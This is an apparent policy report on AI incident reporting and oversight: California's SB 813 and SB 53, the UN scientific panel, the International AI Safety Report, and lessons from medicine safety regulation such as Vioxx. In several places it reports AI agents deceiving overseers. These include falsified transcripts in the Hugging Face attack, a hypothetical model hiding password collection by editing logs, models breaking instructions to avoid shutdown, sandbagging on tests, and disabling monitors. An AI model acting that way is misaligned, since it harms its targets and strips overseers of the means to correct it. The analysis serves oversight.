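Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first, which gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". These are auditors whom the agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risk. A company under review may pay its verifier a market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The verifier's operations and management must also be independent of the company.

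The second bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier. If someone later sues over harm from a model, a court may consider an audit that followed the state's standards, though the audit isn't conclusive. This gives a careful company some reason to order an audit, but it also gives companies that expect a bad result a reason to avoid one.

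An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a permanent California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The commission would have written standards for assessing models. The enacted version instead has an existing agency set the criteria for verifiers and review them regularly, with advice from working groups. It does not give the agency the job of assessing incidents, so California still has no permanent expert body to review difficult incident reports.

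California's criteria are due on the day Illinois's audit duty begins, so companies may have to choose their first Illinois auditors before California has recognised any.

### An invented incident in three states

Suppose a company that earns $2 billion a year has engineers in San Francisco, New York and Chicago who use an unreleased model to maintain its software. On 1 March 2027, one engineer discovers that the model has been collecting passwords for an electricity network and editing its activity records to hide this. The model has not used the passwords, and nobody has been harmed.

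The model deceived its developer during ordinary work, so the developer must decide whether the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. On 7 March the developer's staff conclude that it does, because a long blackout could kill more than 50 people.

The California report is due on 16 March, counting from the discovery. The company might argue that it discovered a *critical safety incident* only on 7 March, which would move the date to 22 March. The New York and Illinois reports are due on 10 March if the 72 hours run from the company's conclusion. If they run from the discovery, the reports are due on 4 March, three days before the company reaches that conclusion.

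All three states now have a short description of the event. California's office must review it at some point and may forward it to federal agencies. SB 53 doesn't list the electricity company as a permitted recipient or require the developer to warn the company. Meanwhile, the developer can keep using the model, because none of the three laws appears to let officials order it to stop.

Californians may first hear of the incident on 1 January 2028, 306 days after the discovery, as part of an anonymised total. The total will include it only if the office has finished its review by then. If the model had done the same thing in a test of whether it would hide its activity, the company would not have had to report it.

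### The evidence so far

The best evidence about SB 53 comes from incidents that the law did not require anyone to report. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The law did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either.

Snow's answer was reasonable given what the public knew that day, but it looks weaker now. Arnold and Llerena had argued in July that the attack might fall under the deception category, though they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Sixteen days after the hearing, METR and Redwood Research reported that some of the agents had falsified their transcripts. The test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion for tests of deception probably does not apply.

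The remaining doubt is whether the attack showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack did limited damage, but autonomous cyberattacks are one of the dangers named in SB 53. An expert panel could usefully re-examine that question using the transcripts, but SB 53 provides no panel or procedure for this. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened a separate investigation.

Reports filed by companies provide almost no evidence so far. The first incident report from the office listed in the register kept by California Agency Reports is due in January 2027, and the other two laws are not yet in force. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If the first yearly report contains no incidents, it won't show whether companies are complying, because they may have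 had no incidents or may have failed to report them.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law by requiring that models in training or testing be monitored for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Monitoring would help with incidents that companies fail to notice, but officials would learn of them only if the amendment also widened the duty to report.

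### Whether fast reports are enough

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends California's approach as a way to learn before regulating more heavily. Companies hold much of the expertise and design their own safety practices, while the government collects evidence and checks their claims. Detailed rules written in 2025 might have been obsolete by 2026. A short report also takes little work, so a company can send one before it understands the cause of an incident.

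Short reports can be useful if they reach someone who can act. Services Australia, which controlled its Medicare portal, closed it after a short email from OpenAI. But an emergency office in California has no control over a developer's model or a victim's computers.

Arnold and Llerena argue that if reports sit in a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting without getting most of the benefit. They also think the reports contain too little information, because officials would need to know how hard it was for the agents to escape, whether there had been earlier warnings and when the company planned to resume its tests. *Trust but Verify* accepts part of this criticism, since it calls for California to get enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

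A state can require quick reports and still have experts review the evidence. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a quick report would interfere with the response, the company could send a simple notice first and a fuller account later. Officials could then set a deadline for experts to assess the fuller account.

California would probably need a new law to do this, because SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make regulations only to accept reporting under equivalent federal rules. New York could act sooner. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the Department of Financial Services' rulemaking power as broad, so the department may be able to require fuller reports and set itself a deadline for answering them.

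## The United Nations panel and the International AI Safety Report

California's emergency office receives incident reports but has no expert panel to assess them. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the team that writes the International AI Safety Report both have many experts, but no company has to send them a report and no government has to act on their conclusions.

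Both groups review published research and explain it to governments. Neither can send a regulator a formal warning like the EU panel's qualified alert, and neither reports to a meeting of treaty parties that then votes. But a shared assessment may be the only one many governments have. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, and that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions of how to govern it.

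### The UN panel's mandate and members

The UN General Assembly set the panel's mandate in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel's task is to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses, by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". It must produce one summary report a year and may add shorter briefs on particular topics. The resolution gives the panel no power to demand a company's documents.

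The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel may tell governments that current tests can't show whether a model is hiding an ability, but it shouldn't tell them to ban the model. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. In a passage about persuasive and flattering chatbots, the panel's first report says that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems. A government that opposes AI regulation could fairly call that a recommendation.

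The UN Secretary-General published criteria, held an open call and recommended 40 people for the panel. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. More than 2,600 people had applied or been nominated, and three UN bodies reviewed them, according to the Inquirer. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

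The US government objected. Its representative said that the country would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and called the selection of panel members "nontransparent". The panel has no authority over AI, so the first complaint is weak. The complaint about selection is stronger, because the Secretary-General was asked to recommend exactly as many people as there were seats, which left governments no choice between candidates.

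UN panel members must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their term, but a conflict does not disqualify them. Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, sits on the panel, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. The EU's scientific panel could not have accepted her, because its members may not work for an AI provider. She is one of 40 members and serves in a personal capacity, and people inside the companies know things that academics don't. However, the UN panel works by broad consensus, so a few determined members can soften a sentence that would have survived a majority vote.

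The resolution also encourages companies, governments and foundations to support the panel with voluntary contributions. Donors' names must be public, so readers can at least see whether a company helped pay for an assessment of its own industry.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

The members had less than five months to write their first report. They split into seven working groups, met in person once, in Madrid in April, and published on 1 July. They called the report preliminary because the first full annual report is due in 2027. Its main findings are:

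- AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to test it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Some models can also recognise a test and mislead the people running it.
- Nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory experiments, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
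- A few companies and countries dominate development. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025.
- The benefits are real but depend on local conditions. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it prevented blindness because clinics were already in place to treat them.
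- Governments and companies use more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, technical standards and codes of ethics, but rarely measure whether they work.

The panel also lists questions it can't yet answer. Employment has fallen by roughly 15% among US workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. Research suggests that AI is making it easier for non-experts to develop biological weapons, but the panel considers the size of that risk poorly understood.

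Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio, told the General Assembly in June that consensus would make the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Consensus therefore sets a high standard of evidence, so readers can have some confidence in what the report includes, but they shouldn't assume that a risk is small because the report covers it only briefly.

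The panel could reduce this problem by reporting the range of its members' views. It already reports a range of economic forecasts, from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. It gives no such range for the chance of losing control of AI, although a government might find an estimate such as "between 1% and 20%, depending on the expert" more useful than a sentence everyone could agree on.

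A review of published research is also partly out of date by the time it appears. The report cites a test in which AI agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. The panel warns that models have improved since the test and that readers should treat the results as a minimum.

### From the report to the Global Dialogue

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where the panel presents its report to governments, companies and other groups. The UN Transcripts page for the launch lists the first Dialogue for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, so delegates had five days to read the report. Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

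The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. Its two co-chairs write a summary, and the panel's co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. If the panel reported that AI agents in hospitals were switching off their own activity logs, ministers could discuss the problem in Geneva, but none would have to respond.

The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*. Its co-chairs will consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology. During that review, the General Assembly, whose member governments receive the panel's findings, may decide whether the panel continues.

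This lack of power may help the panel agree. Its members include people from China, Russia, Iran, Israel and the United States, and Ressa said that national differences had been easier to overcome than she expected. Governments would have a much stronger reason to pressure the scientists if a finding could lead directly to a ban. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies need both political legitimacy and scientific independence, and lose authority if they get the balance wrong.

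### The brief on the Hugging Face attack

The panel can move faster than its yearly cycle. On 21 September it published a brief on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, 62 days after OpenAI admitted its role and 26 days after the detailed public reports. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* cites the brief's figures for the number of agents and messages, which match those METR and Redwood Research published in August. The panel therefore probably worked from their report and had no separate access to OpenAI's records.

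The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI contributed by interpreting the evidence. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its press release for the brief, gives two explanations. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel concludes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

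The public evidence supports the cybersecurity explanation more directly, because OpenAI has described the warnings it missed. The training explanation is plausible, and the panel also draws on other research into agents that pursue unwanted goals. But METR and Redwood could not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so the panel's most serious claim concerns the part of the incident that outsiders know least about.

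Members were more cautious in person. On the day the brief came out, Bengio told journalists to distinguish between what scientists know and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", according to The Straits Times. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control. In response, Guterres encouraged, but did not require, experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel.

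### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Its second edition came out on 3 February 2026. Bengio chairs the report, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl are the lead writers, and the writing team has more than 30 members. More than 100 experts contributed.

Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated someone to an advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues say that the panel gave only technical feedback, that the writers had full discretion over the content, and that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

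Several Americans helped write the report, but the United States is not among the 29 countries. This is a significant gap because the US government has more influence than any other over the companies whose models the report discusses.

The 2026 edition is narrower in scope than the UN panel's report. It covers "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose systems, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and leaves out privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition included.

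The International AI Safety Report has to stop adding evidence some time before publication. The 2026 edition stopped around December 2025, about two months before it was published. Important results can arrive after the cutoff, as they did for the 2025 edition. Its writing ended on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced much better test results from a new model called o3. Bengio had to add a note about them at the front of the finished report.

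Bengio said the field was moving too fast for a single yearly publication, so the team has also published shorter "Key Updates" between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. These updates cover new research sooner than the next edition would, but they still rely on published work.

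The Safety Report and the UN panel's report are not independent. Bengio leads both, and two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel. The UN report also cites the Safety Report for several important claims, including its account of how little outsiders can check. A minister who reads the same conclusion in both reports therefore does not have two independent confirmations of it.

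### Evidence that companies have not published

The UN panel acknowledges that it depends on companies. It says government experts mainly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share", that developers largely design their own safety tests, and that public assurance therefore depends on developers' goodwill. The panel may consult outside experts informally, and Bengio told the General Assembly that it might set up a way to consult more people. An employee or researcher with new evidence still has no formal way to submit it to the panel.

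The Safety Report's team has somewhat closer contact with companies. Eighteen industry organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reviewed a draft, and the writers considered their comments. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the gap between what developers and outsiders know. They also note that systematic data on how often harms happen is limited, even for well-documented harms such as AI-assisted fraud.

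A company reviewer can correct a mistake, but the writers can't compel the company to show its evidence. Suppose a developer has found, in unpublished tests, that its newest model disables a monitor in one attempt out of 50. Its reviewer reads a sentence saying researchers have seen this only in older models. The reviewer may say nothing, or may say the sentence is out of date without supplying the data. In the second case, the writers must either take the company's word or leave the sentence as it is.

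The UN panel would like AI to undergo independent testing comparable to that for medicines and aircraft. It adds that outsiders could check a closed model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty only if developers gave trusted evaluators deeper access. Neither the panel nor the Safety Report's team can arrange that access, so a government would have to require it or a company would have to agree to it.

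### The evidence dilemma

Both groups use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. The UN panel puts more weight on the danger of waiting, which is that the evidence may arrive too late to use.

The dilemma is less severe for some measures than for others. Governments need less evidence to require companies to keep logs of what their agents do than to ban a whole type of model. Keeping logs costs little, and a government can repeal the rule if the logs prove useless. A ban is expensive, and a company that has dismissed its researchers can't easily restart the work.

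In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Abdulla (2026), in *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control*, says the order followed a report, which Anthropic disputed, that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards and find weaknesses in software. Anthropic switched off both models worldwide. It then added safeguards and worked with federal agencies, and the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

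Customers lost access for less than a month, which was a real drawback, and the department acted on disputed evidence. But the restriction was reversible, and Anthropic had a strong reason to supply information quickly because its models were off the market. Neither international group could have produced an assessment in three days.

Waiting also makes sense only if the evidence is likely to improve, and in some areas it may get worse. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and the UN panel warns that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A government that waits a year for better test results may find the additional results less trustworthy.

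### How much evidence to require

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and his co-authors argue that scientific understanding should guide AI policy, and that policy should in turn help produce more evidence. Governments could encourage companies to test models before release and disclose more about their safety practices. They could also monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith.

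These measures are useful whether AI turns out to be more or less dangerous than people expect. If the danger is small, governments will have grounds to drop expensive rules, and if it is large, they will find out sooner. But governments still have to decide what to do in the meantime. California's SB 53 is mainly a law for gathering evidence, but officials said it did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Bommasani and his co-authors could fairly answer that California asked for too little, because a broader reporting duty would have brought in more evidence without restricting any model.

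In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because companies decide what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and a danger that has never occurred leaves no record. They also worry that people use calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as the tobacco industry did in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry did in the 1980s.

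The historical comparison shows that the tactic exists, but the danger was real in both cases. Other cases, such as that of the sweetener saccharin, turned out differently. US regulators proposed banning it in 1977 after studies in rats, and in 2000 the government removed it from its list of suspected causes of cancer. A company that asks for more evidence may be stalling or may be right. Officials can more easily tell which if they ask what specific result would change the company's mind and how long it would take to get it.

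The argument about who holds the data is stronger, and the incidents of 2026 support it. METR and Redwood at first saw only about 30% of the relevant activity in the Hugging Face attack, and nobody outside OpenAI could have known what was missing. If a government acts only on proof held by the company, the company can avoid regulation by not running a test or not publishing the result.

A government could remove that advantage by making missing evidence count against the company by default. A strict version of this rule would keep every advanced model off the market, because no current test can rule out every dangerous ability. A more practical rule would name the tests and records that a company must supply before releasing a model. The government would then decide how much of the remaining uncertainty to accept.

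The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Casper and his co-authors also say that the first aim of regulation should be to find and study risks, and they list 15 goals for this, including incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The papers differ mainly in whether they give more weight to the danger of basing rules on hype or the danger of setting a standard of evidence so high that governments never act. Casper and Bommasani both belonged to the writing group for the 2026 Safety Report.

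The right standard of evidence depends on the cost of the measure and the harm it might prevent, so one standard won't fit every decision. EU law already sets a lower standard for an alert from its scientific panel than for measures against a provider. In the hospital agent example, where a real fault would cost €100 million, suspension made sense if the chance of a fault was above 10%. If the government only requests the agent's logs, which would cost €100,000, a 0.1% chance is enough, provided the logs would allow it to prevent the harm.

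### What a delay costs

If an AI capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) during a review that takes *T* months. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of software tasks that models can reliably complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(12/4) = 8 during a one-year review. If the best models could reliably complete a one-hour task when the review began, they would be able to complete an eight-hour task when it ended.

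The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts the doubling time at four to seven months. The table shows both figures.

| Period | Months | Growth if *d* = 4 | Growth if *d* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office's time limit for a qualified alert | 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| OpenAI's admission to the UN panel's brief | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Appointment of the UN panel to its preliminary report | About 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
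| One yearly edition to the next | 12 | 8 | 3.3 |
| End of evidence for one edition to publication of the next | 14 | 11.3 | 4 |

The last row is the most relevant to readers who rely on a yearly report. Just before the next edition appears, the evidence in the current one is about 14 months old, because the writers stopped collecting it two months before publication. To keep the growth below a factor of 2, the evidence must never be older than *d*. At the faster rate, this requires updates at least every four months, and more often once the writing time is included.

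The result is very sensitive to *d*. Over a year, growth is a factor of 8 if *d* is four months and 3.3 if it is seven. The Safety Report's figures suggest that growth was slower in 2025. The tasks agents could reliably complete went from under 10 minutes to about half an hour, roughly a threefold increase, which implies a doubling time of under eight months. The formula also assumes steady growth and is based on software tasks, so it is of little use for estimating progress in persuasion or biology.

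Risk does not necessarily rise in step with the length of tasks that models can complete. Suppose a certain cyberattack takes a person ten hours of unaided work. The risk of that attack may hardly change as models go from one-hour to eight-hour tasks, then rise sharply with the next doubling, to 16 hours, which takes only four months. Whether anyone carries out the attack also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well the victims protect themselves.

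The ability to find security flaws can also help defenders. The UN panel reports that Firefox's developers fixed about 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after they began using advanced models to look for them. An eightfold increase in model capability might make some systems safer if defenders get access to the models first and install the fixes in time.

The formula describes the best models available, not the model under review, which may not change at all. A year-long study of one model can be correct but come too late, because by then most users have moved to its successor. If the governing body keeps the model off the market during the review, the public is not exposed to it, and the delay mainly deprives people of its benefits.

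Reviewers also can't start until they know there is something to review. In the Medicare case, 83 days passed between the agent's access and OpenAI's notice to Australia. At a doubling time of four months, that delay means growth by a factor of 1.6 before any outside expert could have started a review.

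## Medicines: safety signals, review committees and the rofecoxib case

A review of an AI incident usually can't start until the developer reports it. With medicines, doctors and patients can also report suspected side effects directly to regulators, who search the reports for patterns. In Europe, a permanent expert committee then assesses the patterns that look serious.

The manufacturer still runs most of the trials of its medicine and holds the results. The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, stayed on the market for four and a half years after a large trial found more heart attacks among people taking it than among people taking an older drug. US regulators knew this for most of that time but had to negotiate with Merck over the wording of the label.

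### From a suspected side effect to a signal

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs EudraVigilance, a database of suspected side effects. Companies must report serious cases within 15 days of learning of them and other cases within 90 days. Doctors and patients can report any side effect they suspect.

A safety signal is information suggesting that a medicine may cause a previously unknown harm, or that a known harm is more common or more severe than people thought. According to EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026), the link must be likely enough to justify checking it. This standard is about as low as the "reason to suspect" that the EU's AI panel needs to issue an alert. EMA's *Signal management* adds that the patient's illness or another medicine may turn out to have caused the harm.

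One way to find signals is to look for a side effect that makes up an unusually large share of a medicine's reports. Suppose 20 of a database's 1,000 reports about a drug (2%) mention blood clots. If clots appear in only 0.5% of the reports about all other medicines, the ratio is 2 / 0.5 = 4. The database counts reports, not users, so this ratio does not mean that the drug makes clots four times as likely. A newspaper story about clots can raise the ratio by prompting more people to report them. EMA therefore also keeps a list of serious conditions that medicines often cause, and its staff examine reports of these closely whatever the ratio.

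Whoever finds a signal must first validate it, which means checking that the evidence justifies a closer look. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) lists what to consider, including:

- whether the medicine's leaflet already mentions the side effect
- how many cases there are, compared with the number of people taking the medicine
- whether symptoms began at a plausible time, stopped when the patient stopped the medicine and returned when the patient took it again
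- whether higher doses produce more cases
- how severe the effect is and whether patients recover

Next, either a member of the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) or a country acting for the others decides whether the committee should discuss the signal. PRAC includes a member from each EU country, independent experts, and representatives of patients and health professionals.

The committee sets each signal's priority by how much it could affect public health or the medicine's balance of benefits and risks, and appoints a rapporteur to lead the assessment. It may decide that routine monitoring is enough, ask for more data or a new study, or recommend a warning, an inspection or an EU-wide review.

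PRAC requests data directly from the company, whereas the EU's AI panel has to persuade the AI Office before a company receives a request.

Companies have more discretion over the signals they find themselves. Since August 2025, EMA has asked all companies to use EudraVigilance as an additional source of information and to handle validated signals through their own procedures. They must keep the product's leaflet up to date and describe the signals in periodic safety reports, but they must warn the authorities promptly only if they consider the problem urgent. If a company misjudges the urgency, the authorities can still find the pattern themselves when the side effects are in the database, but not when the evidence is in the company's unpublished trial.

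### Time limits for an ordinary signal

| Step | Who acts | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that PRAC should discuss the signal | A PRAC rapporteur or the lead country | 30 days |
| Set a priority and ask for data | PRAC | At one of its meetings |
| Supply the data | The company | 2 months |
| Assess the data | PRAC | 60 days |
| Publish the recommendation | EMA | Within a month of the meeting |
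| Apply to change the product information | The companies that sell the medicine | PRAC decides, for example 2 or 3 months |

The steps up to PRAC's assessment take about five months, not counting the wait for a meeting. PRAC can shorten or extend the periods for data and assessment. A company that cannot meet its deadline must explain why and propose a new date, and the medicine normally stays on sale in the meantime.

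That default favours the company, but the process is fairly public. EMA publishes the confirmed signals on PRAC's agenda, the deadlines for company data and every recommendation. A doctor can therefore see that a review is under way and roughly when it should end. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, could receive and close an alert about a model without the model's users hearing of it.

### Referrals and temporary measures

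If a problem may require more than an addition to the leaflet, an EU country or the European Commission can start a referral, a formal review that leads to a decision for the whole EU. EMA's *Referral procedures* describes several types. Article 20 of the EU's medicines regulation covers products with an EU-wide licence, while Article 31 of the medicines directive can cover products that individual countries have licensed. Article 107i of the directive provides an urgent procedure for situations such as a country considering suspending a medicine.

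| | Article 31 safety referral | Article 107i urgent procedure |
|---|---|---|
| PRAC's recommendation | 60 days, with up to 90 more if needed | 60 days, or fewer if PRAC agrees |
| Review by a second committee | 30 days | 30 days |
| Longest total for both committees | 180 days | 90 days |

In both procedures, PRAC makes a recommendation and others make the final decision. For a medicine with an EU-wide licence, the recommendation goes to EMA's main medicines committee and then to the Commission, which makes the binding decision. For nationally licensed medicines, it goes to a group representing the EU countries. If the countries all agree, they carry out the decision themselves, and if only a majority agrees, the Commission decides. The Commission has 15 days to draft a decision and must then consult the countries, so the urgent procedure can take longer than 90 days.

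The urgent procedure also lets outsiders submit evidence. According to *Title IX Pharmacovigilance*, the directive's section on monitoring medicines, EMA must announce the review and tell companies, health professionals and the public that they have a right to send information. EMA's *Timetable Safety referrals (Art 107i, urgent Union procedure)* (2026) schedules the steps in advance, from the rapporteurs' first report, through other members' comments, to PRAC's recommendation.

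Governments can take a medicine off sale within a day, before the scientific question is settled. According to EMA's guidance on referrals, the responsible committee can in exceptional cases adopt temporary measures at its first meeting and continue the assessment afterwards. A country can also suspend a medicine on its own territory if public health urgently requires it, but it must inform the Commission, EMA and the other countries by the next working day. The Commission can ask countries to act at any stage.

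### The AstraZeneca vaccine in 2021

In March 2021, several European countries paused AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of unusual blood clots in recently vaccinated people. The clots formed in places such as the veins that drain the brain, and patients also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help blood clot. PRAC reviewed the reports as a safety signal on a shortened timetable rather than using the urgent referral procedure.

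PRAC's first conclusion, on 18 March, was that a link was possible but not proven. FAMHP, Belgium's medicines agency, reported that the committee had reviewed 18 cases of brain-vein clots and seven of clots in multiple blood vessels, among about 20 million people.

To judge whether the number of cases was unusual, the committee compared it with the number expected without the vaccine. Among people under 50, about 1.35 cases of brain-vein clots would have been expected within 14 days of vaccination, and there were 12. This is much stronger evidence than the total alone, since 18 cases among 20 million people could seem like coincidence.

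On 7 April, 20 days after its first conclusion, PRAC listed the clots as a very rare side effect. Its statement, which Cyprus's Press and Information Office (2021) republished, covered 62 cases of clots in brain veins and 24 in abdominal veins. Eighteen of the patients had died. A week later, EMA (2021) called a causal relationship "plausible" in a safety update. PRAC had also examined the scientific literature, patients' age and sex, and when symptoms began.

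The number of cases rose quickly during the review. The last count is from *EMA review of Oxford/AZ vaccine and rare blood clots* (Collins, 2021).

| Reports up to (2021) | Brain-vein clots | People vaccinated | Cases per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March | 18 | About 20 million | 0.9 |
| 22 March | 62 | About 25 million | 2.5 |
| 4 April | 169 | About 34 million | 5.0 |

The reported rate of clots rose fivefold in three weeks because clots could take up to two weeks to appear and doctors who had read about them were more likely to recognise and report them, not because the vaccine had become more dangerous. A panel that has to give fast advice should therefore expect its first count to be too low and say when it will review the evidence again, as PRAC did.

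PRAC concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks overall, but countries responded differently to its assessment. Germany restricted the vaccine mainly to people aged 60 and over, and Denmark stopped using it. These decisions need not contradict PRAC, because a country with few infections and enough of another vaccine loses less by giving this one up, and younger people benefit less from it because they are less likely to die of COVID-19.

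### The VIGOR trial

Merck began selling Vioxx in the United States in 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach ulcers because they block two related enzymes, one of which helps protect the stomach. Vioxx mainly blocked the other enzyme.

To find out whether Vioxx (rofecoxib) caused fewer ulcers than naproxen, Merck paid for a trial called VIGOR. It randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to take either 50 mg of Vioxx once a day or 500 mg of naproxen twice a day, for a median of nine months. Claire Bombardier and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. The Vioxx group had 2.1 cases of serious stomach problems per 100 patients a year, compared with 4.5 in the naproxen group. But 17 people in the Vioxx group (0.4%) had heart attacks, compared with four in the naproxen group (0.1%).

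Merck attributed the difference in heart attacks to naproxen preventing them rather than Vioxx causing them. This was plausible because naproxen, like aspirin, makes platelets less likely to stick together. VIGOR could not test this explanation because it had no placebo group, and the difference would look the same whether Vioxx was harmful or naproxen was protective.

The size of the difference was a reason to doubt that naproxen's protective effect explained it. If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented 13 of 17 heart attacks, or 76%, whereas aspirin had prevented 44% in a large trial of US doctors. However, there were few heart attacks, so the data were also consistent with a reduction of as little as 30%, which would have been ordinary for a drug of this kind.

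Merck could also cite a 2001 analysis by Marvin Konstam and colleagues, some of them Merck employees, which pooled the company's trials and found no excess of heart attacks and similar events compared with placebo. But many of these trials were short or used lower doses than VIGOR. In 2004, Peter Jüni and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that in the trials available by the end of 2000, Vioxx users had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as patients in the comparison groups. They also estimated from other studies that naproxen reduced heart attacks by only about 14%, far too little to explain the difference in heart attacks in VIGOR.

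### From the advisory committee to the withdrawal

Merck sent the VIGOR results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in June 2000. On 8 February 2001, the FDA asked its advisory committee on arthritis drugs to discuss them. The committee could not tell which explanation of the heart findings was right, but it advised the agency to put the findings on the label.

The new label appeared on 11 April 2002, 427 days after the meeting. It mentioned the heart attacks in VIGOR under "Precautions", a less prominent section than "Warnings", where the FDA had proposed to put them. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, later told the Senate that the agency could not dictate the wording and had to negotiate with the company. Its main alternative was to start proceedings to remove the drug from the market, which would have been hard to justify while the cause of the difference in heart attacks was unclear.

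Vioxx remained on sale during the talks, so Merck had little reason to finish them quickly. In May 2001 it claimed in a press release that the drug had a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile". In a warning letter to Merck that September, the FDA called this claim "simply incomprehensible", given the heart attacks in VIGOR. Doctors who had read only the press release would have had a very different impression of the drug than the FDA's advisers did.

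Another Merck trial, APPROVe, settled the question, although it was designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon from coming back. Among 1,287 patients on 25 mg of Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Allowing for the time patients spent in the trial, the rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients a year, or about seven extra events a year for every 1,000 users. Naproxen could not explain the difference because the comparison group did not take it.

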